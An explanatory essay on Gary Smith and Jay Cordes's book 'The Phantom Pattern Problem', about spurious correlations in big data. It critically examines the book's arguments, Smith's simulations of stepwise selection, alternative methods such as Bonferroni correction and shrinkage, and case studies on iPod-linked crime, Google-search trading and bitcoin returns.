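# Gary Smith and Jay Cordes's "The Phantom Pattern Problem" (2020)

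## The book, its authors and its main claim

*The Phantom Pattern Problem: The Mirage of Big Data* is a popular book on statistics by the economist Gary Smith and the data scientist Jay Cordes, published by Oxford University Press in September 2020. It is about phantom patterns, which are coincidental patterns in past data that have little or no power to predict new data. Smith and Cordes think such patterns have always fooled people, and that large data sets and cheap computing have made the problem much worse. They call this the paradox of big data: the more data people search for patterns, the more likely a pattern they find is to be worthless. In the book's abstract, they write that the chance of a discovered pattern being useful is "rapidly approaching zero".

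### The authors and their other books

Smith taught economics at Yale in the 1970s and at Pomona College in California from 1981, and is now an emeritus professor there. Much of his research debunks dubious uses of data, according to his Pomona faculty page, *Gary N. Smith*. The page also lists surprising findings of his own, including that stocks with clever ticker symbols beat the market, which seems similar to the kind of pattern the book warns about. Cordes graduated from Pomona in 1993 and worked as a data scientist in business before the two began writing together.

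Their book is one of a series of four with overlapping arguments. Smith argued in *The AI Delusion* (2018) that computers are dangerous less because they are smarter than people than because people believe they are, and so trust them with important decisions. That book already had chapters on patterns in randomness and on tortured data. Smith and Cordes's first joint book, *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019), collected successes and failures for working data scientists and won a publishers' award for popular science and mathematics. *The Phantom Pattern Problem* is devoted to one of those failures, mistaking coincidence for knowledge. Smith returned to the subject without Cordes in *Distrust* (2023), whose subtitle Salon's *Gary N. Smith* gives as "Big Data, Data-Torturing, and the Assault on Science".

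Much of the publicity for the 2020 book came from one outlet, Mind Matters News, which interviewed Smith, ran his columns and reported that the writer David Auerbach had picked the book as one of the year's best on science and technology. The site's contributor page, *Gary Smith*, describes him as a frequent contributor, and he has since used the site to criticise generative AI. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute, publishes Mind Matters News. The Center's *About the Center* page gives its mission as studying AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". An organisation with that mission has its own reasons to like a book that defends human judgement against algorithms, though this doesn't affect whether the book's statistics are sound.

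### The iCrime wave

The book opens with a 2007 proposal by two researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, that the spread of the iPod, Apple's portable music player, had helped to push up violent crime in the United States. The philosopher Frank Cabrera summarizes Smith and Cordes's objections in *Correlation isn’t good enough*, a review of the book. The correlation between murders and iPod sales covered only three years, 2004 to 2006. Ice cream sales correlated just as well with violent crime over the same period. The correlation with iPod sales disappeared when the murder rate dropped in 2007.

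A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Adults' heights and weights have a positive correlation, since taller people tend to be heavier. With only three years of data, two quantities can have a very high correlation even if they are unrelated. CBS News' *Is An "iCrime Wave" Plaguing America?* gives the American robbery rate as 137 per 100,000 people in 2004, 141 in 2005 and 149 in 2006, while total iPod sales went from about 5 million to 42 million to nearly 90 million. The two sets of figures have a correlation of 0.99. But the robbery rate also has a correlation of 0.98 with the calendar year, and its correlation with anything else that grew steadily over the period would be about as high. Even among quantities with no trend, whose three values come in random order, one in six will rise both times by chance.

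Researchers usually guard against luck by checking whether a result is statistically significant, which by convention means that chance would produce it in a single test less than 5 percent of the time. Six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 3 percent of the time, so six heads in a row would count as significant evidence that the coin is unfair. The iPod correlation of 0.99 would not be significant. With only three observations, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, according to the standard test. The test also assumes that the observations are independent, but successive years of a trend are related.

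The original report is harder to dismiss than this account suggests. In *Is There an iCrime Wave?*, Roman and Chalfin (2007) wrote mainly about robbery and less about murder, and they explained how iPods could lead to more of it. White earphones advertise an expensive device, the wearer is not listening to the street, and a stolen iPod keeps working because there is no subscription to cancel. They made three predictions: robbery should have grown faster than other crimes for gain, young offenders should account for much of the growth, and the timing should match the iPod's arrival in the mass market.

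The figures supported Roman and Chalfin on all three points. Robbery and theft had moved together since 1960, with a correlation of 0.94, yet over 2005 and 2006 robbery rose 9 percent while theft fell 6 percent. Robbery arrests in 2005 rose 11.4 percent among people under 18 and 1.1 percent among adults. On the San Francisco area's BART trains, reported iPod robberies rose from 4 in 2004 to 102 and then 193. Roman and Chalfin still called the national link "purely correlational" and asked readers to treat it with caution. They also expected the wave to fade quickly, because most people who wanted an iPod would soon own one.

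The fall in murders in 2007 does not refute them, since their theory allowed for it. They also did not find the iPod by having a computer search thousands of products. Their weakness is closer to one Smith described in an interview when the book was released, Mind Matters News' *New Book Outlines the Perils of Big (Meaningless) Data* (2020), in which researchers notice a pattern, devise a "semi-plausible" theory to fit it, and then test the theory on the data that suggested it. The match in timing presumably made them think of the iPod, so it could hardly also serve as a test. Other facts fitted the theory badly. CBS News pointed out that crime had risen most in small and midsized cities, which have few crowded subways, and that robberies had also jumped in 2001, before iPods were common. When asked about the rise in homicides, Roman conceded that it was possible "we've got our causation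 backwards".

The case works well as a lesson about short series, but it is an odd choice to introduce the perils of big data. The dataset was tiny, and the researchers had a plausible causal story, which is one of the things Smith and Cordes want people to have.

### The view that the book opposes

Smith and Cordes's main opponents are big data enthusiasts who thought science could now do without much of its old method. Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, put this position most boldly in *The End of Theory* (2008). He wrote that massive data was making it obsolete to frame a hypothesis, build a model and test it. "Correlation is enough," he wrote, and scientists could hand the numbers to very large computers and let algorithms find patterns "where science cannot".

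He could cite real successes. Google ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, with no account of why one page was better than another, and it translated between languages its engineers did not need to know. The biologist Craig Venter sequenced genetic material from the ocean and the air and discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria. He could say almost nothing about them except that their sequences matched nothing on record. But these are not quite cases of trusting an old correlation. A search engine receives new queries every second, so it soon becomes clear when a rule has stopped working, and Venter's unmatched sequences recorded what was present and involved no forecast.

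Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance, and the journalist Kenneth Cukier took a more moderate position than Anderson in *Big Data* (2013). They wrote that society would have to give up "some of its obsession for causality" and that knowing what is happening, without knowing why, is often good enough. They still saw a need for causal studies and controlled experiments in some cases, such as designing a critical aeroplane part, and they expected correlations to show researchers where to look for causes. They also disagreed with Anderson that big data would end theory, arguing that big data itself depends on theories from statistics and computer science.

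Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger present their best cases in *The Rise of Big Data*, a magazine essay adapted from their book. They report that UPS put sensors on its vehicles and learned which patterns of heat and vibration had come before a breakdown, so it could replace parts before they failed. Analysts in New York's city hall combined records on 900,000 buildings from 19 agencies with five years of fire reports to decide which complaints about overcrowded buildings needed urgent attention. Inspectors had been ordering people out on 13 percent of their visits, and with the new ranking the figure rose to 70 percent.

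That result deserves weight because it came from inspections carried out with the finished system, which is close to the check with new data that Smith and Cordes demand. One surprising predictor was a permit for exterior brickwork, which was associated with fewer severe fires. An owner who pays for brickwork may well look after the wiring too, which would explain the pattern without the brickwork itself preventing fires. Smith and Cordes accept a shared cause of this kind as an explanation. They differ from Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier here mostly over whether someone must have such an explanation before relying on the pattern.

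Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger's essay also contains a pure example of data mining, which in Smith and Cordes's sense means searching data for patterns without a hypothesis fixed in advance. Google's researchers took the 50 million most common search terms from 2003 to 2008 and had a program rank them by how well they tracked official flu records. After nearly half a billion calculations, they kept 45 terms, all connected with flu. The system seemed to work until December 2012, when it apparently overestimated the number of cases. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger took this as a reminder that predictions are only probabilities. A reader of Smith and Cordes would want to know how many of the 45 terms had tracked flu by chance.

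Smith and Cordes start from much the same psychology as Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger say that people see causes where none exist, and conclude that it is sometimes better to "let the data speak". Smith and Cordes say that people see meaning in meaningless patterns, and conclude that people especially need a theory when they consult a large data set.

### The argument through the chapters

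The book's argument begins with evolution in the first chapter, "Survival of the Sweaty Pattern Processors". In *Phantom patterns*, an essay published the month before the book, Smith argues that ancestors who noticed that elephants can lead the way to water, or that a zebra stampede can mean predators, came to dominate the gene pool. Their descendants look for patterns just as eagerly in crime rates and share indexes, where a pattern is much less likely to mean anything. Training does not eliminate this tendency, and Cabrera notes that the book's examples include data scientists, medical researchers, astronomers and economists who fell for useless patterns in their own fields.

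Chance alone produces striking patterns, and Cabrera picks this out as the lesson of the fourth chapter, "Fooled Again and Again". People expect random events to be spread evenly, but they come in clumps. In 100,000 tosses, a fair coin should produce nearly a hundred runs of nine or more heads, and as many of tails. Mind Matters News' *Smith and Cordes’ Phantom Pattern Problem A Top 2020 Book* (2020) quotes a column in which Smith applied the point to maps of cancer rates. The American National Institutes of Health publish rates for 22 cancers in each of more than 3,000 counties, split by sex, four age bands and six racial and ethnic groups, which makes over three million combinations. If only one in a thousand looked alarming by luck, the map would still show some three thousand frightening clusters, and a family living in one could not tell from the map alone whether the cause was a chemical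 plant or chance.

Smith and Cordes turn to computers in the fifth and sixth chapters, "The Paradox of Big Data" and "Fruitless Searches". A person can examine a few dozen relationships in a week and will probably start with the sensible ones, whereas a program can examine millions but can't tell which are sensible. In the essay, Smith gives the example of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, and each day's highest temperature in Curtin, Australia. A computer can calculate how closely the two move together without understanding what a temperature or a share price is. Smith and Cordes also assume that the number of meaningful patterns in the world is more or less fixed while the number of meaningless ones grows with the data. The paradox rests largely on this assumption, which implies that the proportion of patterns that are meaningless rises as the data grows.

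This kind of search also encourages overfitting, which means fitting a model to the chance features of one data set, so that it predicts new data poorly. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten days' temperatures and be badly wrong about the eleventh. The usual precaution is to keep some data, called holdout data, out of the search and use it afterwards to check the results. An analyst with ten years of sales figures might search the first eight and save the last two. A stricter check uses fresh data, which did not exist or which nobody had used when the pattern was found and checked. For the iPod theory, that meant waiting for the 2007 crime figures.

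In the second chapter, "Predicting What Is Predictable", Smith and Cordes explain what distinguishes the patterns that survive. They call a pattern meaningful if it has an underlying causal explanation, and they hold that "consistently reliable predictions with fresh data require a causal structure". Nobody has to know the exact cause, but there has to be a believable candidate. They find none for one of their own examples, a correlation between avocado prices in San Francisco in 2015 and Google searches for the zodiac sign Virgo, so they dismiss it as a coincidence.

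The seventh chapter covers the reproducibility crisis, the discovery that many published scientific results fail when other researchers repeat the work. In an essay quoted in Mind Matters News' *New Book Takes Aim at Phantom Patterns “Detected” by Algorithms*, Smith cites the medical researcher John Ioannidis, who looked at 45 highly regarded studies that reported effective treatments. Other researchers had tried to replicate 34 of them and had confirmed 20. That is a poor record for the best of medicine, but a study of a named treatment has at least a minimal hypothesis, and results can fail to replicate for reasons other than data mining.

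Most of the book consists of examples, told in a conversational style with little mathematics. Cabrera agrees with most of its claims about method but found the number of examples somewhat tedious for a philosopher. He mentions some six pages on the rise and fall of Yahoo, used to show that a chief executive is seldom the reason for a company's success. He also thought the repetition might help readers practise resisting a bad habit. The epilogue, "All About That Bayes", puts the argument in terms of probability: before anyone has looked into a correlation picked at random from a large data set, the chance that it means anything is extremely low.

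## Why searching more variables finds more false patterns

A long run of heads or tails becomes more likely as the number of coin flips grows, because there are more places where a run can start. In *The paradox of big data*, Smith (2020) puts the probability of at least ten heads or ten tails in a row at 0.002 in ten flips, 0.087 in 100 and 0.623 in 1,000. A million flips will more likely than not include a run of at least 20. Similarly, searching through more candidate variables (measured quantities that could be used as predictors) gives more chances to find one that matches the target by luck.

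Such matches look impressive if people work out the odds only after seeing the pattern. The physicist Richard Feynman made fun of this mistake by telling an audience that he had just seen a car with the license plate ARW 357 and asking what the chances were of seeing that one among the state's millions of plates. The sighting would be remarkable only if he had named the plate beforehand. Smith calls this the Feynman trap. He once demonstrated the trap with a data-mining program that was searching Donald Trump's tweets for words that predicted other things. According to Conversable Economist's *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining* (2020), he gave it random numbers to predict, and it found that Trump's use of the word "democrat" had a strong positive correlation with the random numbers five days later.

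Smith also relies on a mathematical argument from Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), which uses Van der Waerden's theorem. The theorem guarantees that any long enough string of symbols from a fixed set has the same symbol at evenly spaced positions. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 to the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 nine-digit strings of zeros and ones contain such a pattern, so the regularity comes from the length alone.

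Calude and Longo go further and conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious, meaning that the same correlations would turn up in randomly generated data. They reason that almost all long strings are random, in the sense that no program can compress them much. But real databases are not random picks from all possible strings. Ordinary files have structure, which is why they can be compressed. Calude and Longo cite a test in which the best file compressor reduced files to about 86 percent of their length on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits has less than one chance in 10<sup>82</sup> of shrinking that much. The theorem therefore proves that some patterns are inevitable, but an analyst can't use it to estimate what share of the patterns in a real data set are false. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data: the End of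 the Scientific Method?*, overstate the theorem when they cite it as proof that false correlations outgrow true ones.

In 1974 researchers reported that reserpine, a popular drug for high blood pressure, greatly increased the risk of breast cancer, and doctors stopped prescribing it. Later studies did not confirm the link. Smith quotes one of the original researchers, who admitted that the team had made "quite literally, thousands of comparisons" between hundreds of exposures and hundreds of outcomes, so some significant results were bound to appear. Testing 200 drugs against 56 types of cancer takes 11,200 comparisons, and chance alone would make about 560 of them significant at the 5 percent level. But two other studies in the same issue of the *Lancet* also reported the link, so one team's many comparisons may not explain the whole error.

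### The share of findings that are real

A short formula gives the share of a search's significant findings that are real:

r = Tw / (Tw + Fa)

Here T is the number of candidate relations that are real, and F is the number that are false. The test detects a real relation with probability w, called its power, and passes a false one with probability a. The expected number of real findings is therefore Tw, and the expected number of false ones is Fa. The formula follows from the reasoning in Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

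Suppose 100 relations are real, and a test detects 80 percent of real relations but also passes 5 percent of false ones. A search of 1,000 candidates should find 80 real relations and 45 false ones, so 64 percent of its findings are real. A search of 100,000 candidates should find the same 80 real relations and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.6 percent of its findings are real.

Smith and Cordes put the same argument in Bayesian terms in their epilogue. A Bayesian takes the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. In this example a significant result multiplies the odds by 16, because a real relation is 16 times as likely to pass the test as a false one. With 1,000 candidates, the result raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9. With 100,000 candidates, the starting odds are 1 to 999 and the result raises them only to 16 to 999, so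 a finding is still very unlikely to be real.

The share falls from 64 percent to 1.6 percent only because the number of real relations stays at 100. If 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates were real, the share would still be 64 percent. Smith (2018) states this condition in *Step away from stepwise*, writing that the ratio of meaningless to true relationships must rise "if there is a fixed set" of true ones. The book's assumption of a fixed number is reasonable for someone who adds the weather in Australian towns to a list of possible predictors of American share prices, but not for a medical researcher who adds blood pressure to a study of heart attacks. People tend to measure the most plausible things first, so the proportion of real relations probably falls as researchers add variables, but more slowly than the formula predicts when T is fixed.

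A second test on holdout data removes most of the false findings. In the search of 100,000 candidates, 64 of the 80 real findings should pass again, along with about 250 of the 4,995 false ones, which raises the share of findings that are real from 1.6 percent to about 20 percent. A third test on fresh data would raise it to about 80 percent, although only 51 of the 100 real relations would pass all three tests.

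Smith (2019), in an earlier working paper also called *The Paradox of Big Data*, measured how often a chance pattern passes a holdout test. In each of 10,000 simulations, he generated a random target and 100 random predictors, picked the best predictor using 100 observations, and tested it on another 100. The chosen predictors had an average correlation with the target of 0.27 in the first half of the data and almost exactly zero in the second, where 530 of them were still significant. The holdout tests thus exposed about 95 percent of the phantom patterns, as they should, though Smith takes the result as a warning about such tests. His better point is that an analyst whose pattern fails can try another. About one useless variable in 400 will pass both tests, so an analyst who keeps reusing the same holdout data makes them part of the search and will eventually find one.

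False patterns are less likely to pass repeated tests on fresh data. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, calculated how replication raises the share of findings that are true. They also cited a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

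### Smith's simulations

For his 2020 paper, Smith built data sets in which he knew which variables mattered. He drew random numbers for between 5 and 1,000 candidate variables. He calculated the outcome as a weighted sum of five of them, the true variables, plus random noise. The rest were nuisance variables, unrelated to the outcome. He used half of the observations to choose and fit a model and kept the other half as holdout data. He ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

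There are 19.4 trillion ways to choose up to ten variables from 100, so he used a shortcut called stepwise selection. Starting with no variables, it tries each candidate and adds the one with the lowest p value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong). It repeats this until no remaining candidate has a p value below 0.05. Choosing ten variables from 100 this way takes only 955 calculations.

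The noise was large enough that even a model with exactly the right variables would have a correlation of only about 0.65 with the outcome. (The paper gives the coefficients as between 2 and 4, but its tables fit a range of 1 to 2, as in the 2018 paper.) These are the average correlations between the models' predictions and the actual outcomes in the holdout data:

| Observations used to fit the model | 5 candidates | 100 candidates | 500 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
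|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.509 | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.478 | 0.266 | 0.245 |
| 500 | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.505 | 0.400 |
| 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.632 | 0.577 | 0.503 |

With 100 observations, increasing the number of candidate variables from 100 to 1,000 cut the correlation between predictions and holdout data from 0.478 to 0.245. The chance that a variable in the model was a nuisance variable rose from 0.599 to 0.969. The fit to the data used in the search improved from 0.780 to a perfect 1.000, because the procedure kept adding variables until it had about 98 for 100 observations. An analyst who looked only at that fit would have preferred the worse model. Smith also ran searches with no true variables. With 500 nuisance variables and 100 observations, the fit was again perfect, but the predictions had an average correlation of zero with the holdout data.

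Nuisance variables can also keep true ones out of the model. Suppose a true variable happens to look weak in the sample, while a nuisance variable matches some of the variation in the outcome that the true variable would explain. The procedure adds the nuisance variable first. The true variable then has less left to explain, so its p value stays above 0.05 and it never enters. Later tests may show that the nuisance variable is useless, but the true one will still be missing. With 100 observations and 100 candidate variables, the model lacked at least one true variable in 50.2 percent of Smith's simulations.

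That figure exaggerates the effect. In the 2018 paper, Smith reports that with just ten candidates, five of them nuisance variables, 40 percent of the models already lacked a true variable, mostly because there were too few observations to detect every real effect. Crowding out matters much more in a wide search. The average model contained 4.5 of the five true variables when there were no other candidates, 4.3 when there were 100 candidates in total, and about 3 when there were 1,000.

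### More variables or more observations

"More data" can mean more variables or more observations of the same variables, and in Smith's table the two have opposite effects. With 100 candidate variables, going from 50 to 1,000 observations raised the holdout correlation from 0.280 to 0.632, nearly the best possible. Smith agrees in the working paper that many observations on a fixed set of variables can test a theory persuasively. His example is an aspirin trial on 22,000 doctors, in which those who took a placebo had more than three times as many fatal heart attacks as those who took aspirin.

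More observations help partly by raising the power of the test. If the test in the earlier example detected only 20 percent of real relations instead of 80 percent, the share of findings from 1,000 candidates that were real would fall from 64 percent to 31 percent. *The N-Pact Factor*, an assessment of psychology journals by the size of their studies, makes the point that fields whose typical study has less power produce a larger proportion of false positives.

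Large samples don't keep nuisance variables out of a model, since 5 percent of them will pass a 5 percent test whatever the sample size. With 1,000 observations and 100 candidates, about half of the variables in Smith's models were still nuisance variables. But chance correlations are weaker in large samples, so the estimated coefficients of these variables were close to zero. A model can therefore contain many phantom patterns and still predict almost as well as possible.

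Data sets usually gain observations and variables together, and in that case Smith's results are more favorable to big data than his conclusion is. The holdout correlation was 0.280 with 50 observations and 100 candidate variables, and 0.400 with ten times as many of each. It also rose in every other pair of settings in his results where both numbers grow tenfold. The proportion of nuisance variables in the model also rose, from 78 to 95 percent in the first case. So the predictions improved even though, as Smith and Cordes say, a typical pattern was more likely to be worthless.

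Every simulation with true variables also included all five from the start. Researchers seldom know that their list of variables is complete, and they can only include a missing cause by adding variables. Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, describe a similar idea behind the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch's defence of big data. Pietsch argues that people learn about causes by seeing what changes when circumstances vary, such as a light coming on when someone flips a switch. Recording more circumstances makes it easier to check that nothing else changed. This is a good reason to collect more variables, but it doesn't justify trusting whichever one has the lowest p value.

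Adding observations also has limits. Canali and Ratti also discuss a different "Big Data paradox", which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng describes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If a survey reaches the wrong people, enlarging it reduces the random error but not the bias, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

### Better ways to search

Stepwise selection with a 5 percent threshold is a weak way to search hundreds of variables. Smith wrote the 2018 paper to persuade researchers to give it up, partly because ordinary p values assume a single test chosen in advance. Many researchers were still using it. He cites a survey of three leading ecology and behaviour journals in 2004, in which 57 percent of the papers with multiple regression results had used a stepwise method. In the 2020 paper he attributes his results to data mining, not to stepwise selection,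 but he ran no other method that could show this.

The simplest improvement is to make the test stricter as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a search of 100,000 candidates would require a p value below 0.0000005. Chance would then produce a false finding in only about one search in twenty. But the stricter threshold also lowers the test's power to detect real relations. A test that detects 80 percent of them at the usual threshold would detect only about 1 percent at the stricter one, so the search would find about one of the 100 real relations. To detect 80 percent again, researchers would need between four and five times as many observations. Geneticists took a similar approach after their early failures. They now use very large samples and usually require a p value below 0.00000005 when they search the whole genome, and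 their findings replicate far better.

A stricter threshold also addresses an objection to Ioannidis's formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, argued that the formula makes even strong studies look like weak evidence. A p value of 0.00001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04, but a calculation based only on whether a result passed the 5 percent threshold treats them alike. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, wrote that his equations work with any threshold. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p values between 0.01 and 0.05.

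Some researchers oppose routine corrections. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that they reduce false alarms but cause researchers to miss more real effects. He also rejected their premise that chance is the first explanation for what researchers observe, because scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. His view makes sense for a study of a few exposures that someone had reason to suspect, but in a blind search of 100,000 candidates, chance is the most likely explanation for a typical result.

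Correcting for the number of variables tested would have made a large difference to Smith's simulations. With 1,000 candidate variables, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005. Given 1,000 observations, all five true variables would pass in nearly every run, and a nuisance variable would pass in only about one run in twenty. The holdout correlation would be close to 0.645, compared with the 0.503 Smith obtained. With only 100 observations, the corrected search would miss most of the true variables, so his warning holds for small samples with many variables, whatever the threshold.

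Ridge regression, a common form of shrinkage, keeps all the variables but penalises large coefficients. It minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients. This pulls every estimate towards zero and limits the damage from a nuisance variable that happens to fit the data. Smith concedes that such methods are an alternative to having experts choose the variables. He notes that they amount to a Bayesian assumption, made before seeing the data, that coefficients are probably small. But that assumption requires no knowledge of the subject being studied, which weakens his claim that only human expertise can separate useful variables from useless ones.

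Ridge regression works best when many variables each have a small effect. It would do badly in Smith's simulations, where five strong variables are mixed with hundreds of useless ones. With 100 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, its holdout correlation would be about 0.13 at best, compared with 0.245 for stepwise selection. The lasso, another form of shrinkage, sets many coefficients to exactly zero and suits such cases better.

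Very large neural networks seem to be an exception to the usual advice about overfitting. A neural network learns by adjusting numbers called weights, and it can have far more weights than training examples, fit those examples exactly and still predict new ones well. Researchers call the underlying pattern double descent. As the number of weights grows, the model's error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where it can only just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. At the peak, very few sets of weights fit the data, and those weights may have to be extreme to match the noise. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find one with small weights, which has much the same effect as shrinkage.

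This depends on the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together, so a network can learn from the broad patterns they share while the noise is spread thinly over many weights. Smith made his candidate variables independent of one another, so they share no such patterns. If a linear model fitted 100 of his observations exactly with the smallest possible weights on 1,000 variables, its holdout correlation would again be about 0.13. Double descent therefore shows that a model with more weights than data need not predict badly, but it wouldn't help an analyst find five real predictors among 1,000 variables that are unrelated to one another. Share prices are harder to classify, and economists dispute whether very complex models can predict returns.

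## Financial predictions and how they fared on later data

Financial markets are convenient for testing Smith and Cordes's argument because they produce fresh data every day. Anyone can apply a pattern found in old share prices to new ones and compare the result with the return from buying and holding an index. Smith has done this with several published patterns and found most of them useless. But a pattern can stop working because other traders have noticed it, and a fund can trail the market because of its fees, so a bad result on later data doesn't always mean the pattern was a phantom.

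### Google searches for "debt"

In 2013 Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and Eugene Stanley reported that changes in Google searches could give early warning of moves in the stock market. They tested 98 search terms, many related to finance, on data from 2004 to 2011. Trading on the best term, "debt", could have returned up to 326 percent, according to Warwick Business School, where Preis worked. Maclean's put the return from buying and holding at 16 percent.

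Each week Preis and his colleagues compared the number of searches for a term with its average over the preceding weeks. If searches had risen, the simulated investor sold the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. If searches had fallen, the investor bought the index the following Monday and, as Smithsonian Magazine explained, sold it a week later. The researchers suggested that worried investors look for information before they sell.

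Smith criticized the study in the Mind Matters column *Ransacking Flawed Data For Hidden Treasures Seldom Ends Well*. He puts the annual return at 23.0 percent for trading on searches for "debt" and 2.2 percent for holding the index. But the researchers had tried 588 strategies, using averages over one to six weeks for each of the 98 search terms. If they also considered the opposite rule, buying when searches rose, they tried 1,176. The best-performing strategy used "debt" with a three-week average.

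These amounted to fewer than 1,176 separate chances to get lucky, since a three-week and a four-week average of the same searches give much the same signals. But testing 98 terms was enough to make a lucky result likely. A t statistic divides an average return by its standard error, which measures how much the average varies by chance, and a value of about 2 counts as significant in a single test. In Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, the t statistic is 2.3 for "debt" and 2.2 for the runner-up, "color". If all 98 terms had been worthless and unrelated to one another, the best would still have reached 2.3 about two times in three.

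Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also tried the strategy on the names of 200 medical conditions, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all unrelated to finance. They used a ten-week average and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. "Moon Patrol", an arcade game, did best of all the terms, with a t statistic of 2.7. "Bone cancer" reached 2.4, and the best financial terms, "investment" and "Nasdaq", reached 2.0. The medical list was twice as long as the financial one, so it had more chances to produce a high score, but the financial terms showed no special predictive power.

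In the original study, the financial terms did somewhat better than zero on average, and not just at the top of the list, which is harder to attribute to luck. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed suspected that hindsight had influenced the choice of terms. Preis and his colleagues had found some of them with a Google tool that listed words related to finance at the time of the study, after the 2008 crash had drawn attention to debt. The tool could not show which words had been related to finance in 2004. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014), in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, averaged the strategy's results over all the financial terms and a hundred averaging periods, and subtracted trading costs, the t statistic was only 0.37.

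Smith tested the "debt" strategy on the years after the study, from February 2011 to the end of 2018. It returned 2.81 percent a year, while holding the Dow returned 8.60 percent. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $12,400 with the strategy and $19,100 with the Dow.

The comparison is a little unfair to the strategy because share prices rose for most of those years, and anyone who bets on falling prices about half the time misses most of such a rise. An investor who tossed a coin each week to decide whether to buy or sell would have earned roughly nothing, so 2.81 percent is no worse than chance. Share prices also vary so much that luck could easily move an eight-year average by five percentage points a year. The retest therefore rules out anything like 23 percent a year, but it can't distinguish a small real advantage from none. A second period that included a long fall in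 prices would have better tested a rule meant to warn of falls.

Preis had offered another reason the strategy might fail, telling Science News in *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves* that the signal could become useless if many people learned about it. In that case, traders would be competing away a real pattern, as they do in an efficient market. But Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed found that the average return from the financial terms was already flat from 2011, two years before the study appeared. Two years is a short period, but the flat returns fit a phantom pattern better than a real one that publicity destroyed.

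Google searches may have contained some real information, but apparently none that investors couldn't get from past prices. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also tested searches for the names and ticker symbols of the companies in the S&P 100 index, using machine learning to decide how each share responded. This earned about 0.18 percent a week after trading costs, with a t statistic of 2.9. The same software earned 0.17 percent a week from past prices alone, and no more from prices and searches together. The researchers warned that their methods had not been available for most of the period, and using later methods makes old prices look easier to predict than they were.

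The study also raises a problem for Smith's remedy. He defends the researchers' decision to favour financial words because he thinks using expertise is generally better than searching blindly. But the strategy failed even though they used expertise and there was a believable explanation for "debt".

### The bitcoin study

Smith's other main example is Liu and Tsyvinski (2018), *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency*, a working paper by two Yale economists. They compared the returns on bitcoin and two other digital currencies with many other quantities, including exchange rates, metal prices and the share prices of hundreds of industries. Smith quotes them as saying, "We don't give explanations, we just document this behavior." He counted 810 coefficients for bitcoin, of which 63 were significant at the 10 percent level, fewer than the roughly 81 that chance alone would produce.

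The low count does little damage to Liu and Tsyvinski's case, because they mostly claimed to have found few real relationships. If they were right, one would expect a low count. They mainly concluded that bitcoin did not behave like shares, currencies or precious metals. When they tested 155 factors that other researchers had used to explain share returns, they reported that four were significant and that the four formed no pattern.

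Smith's criticism fits Liu and Tsyvinski's work on industries much better. They reported that, of 30 broad American industries, consumer goods and healthcare tended to rise with bitcoin, while fabricated products and metal mining tended to fall. At the 10 percent significance level, chance alone would produce an average of three such results in 30. Their own tables also show that when the data start in August 2013 instead of January 2011, the only significant industry is printing and publishing, which wasn't one of the four. Yet they concluded that the technology behind bitcoin could affect a number of important industries. The abstract of the published version, *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (2021), doesn't mention industries.

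The published abstract still includes two of the original findings, momentum and investor attention. Momentum means that a rise tends to follow a rise. In the working paper, an unusually good week for bitcoin (one standard deviation above average) predicted an extra 3.16 percent return the next week. This weekly result was significant by both methods Liu and Tsyvinski used, but the next-day result was significant by only one. They measured attention by Google searches and Twitter posts, and found that an unusual rise in searches for "Bitcoin" predicted an extra 1.84 percent return the next week.

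Smith reports in *Torturing data to predict bitcoin prices*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Distrust*, that he and Owen Rosebeck tested the attention findings on the following year. Seven of the 14 correlations with Google searches and three of the seven with Twitter posts had looked promising, but none was useful on the new data. One of the industry correlations, with makers of paperboard boxes, held up, which Smith calls a coincidence.

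A year is too short to settle the matter because bitcoin is so volatile. If weekly returns varied as much as those in the working paper, an estimate from 52 weeks would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a real effect of 1.84 points would usually go undetected. Seven results out of 14 is also far more than the one or two expected by chance in independent tests, but these tests were not independent. They used the same searches to predict overlapping stretches of the same boom.

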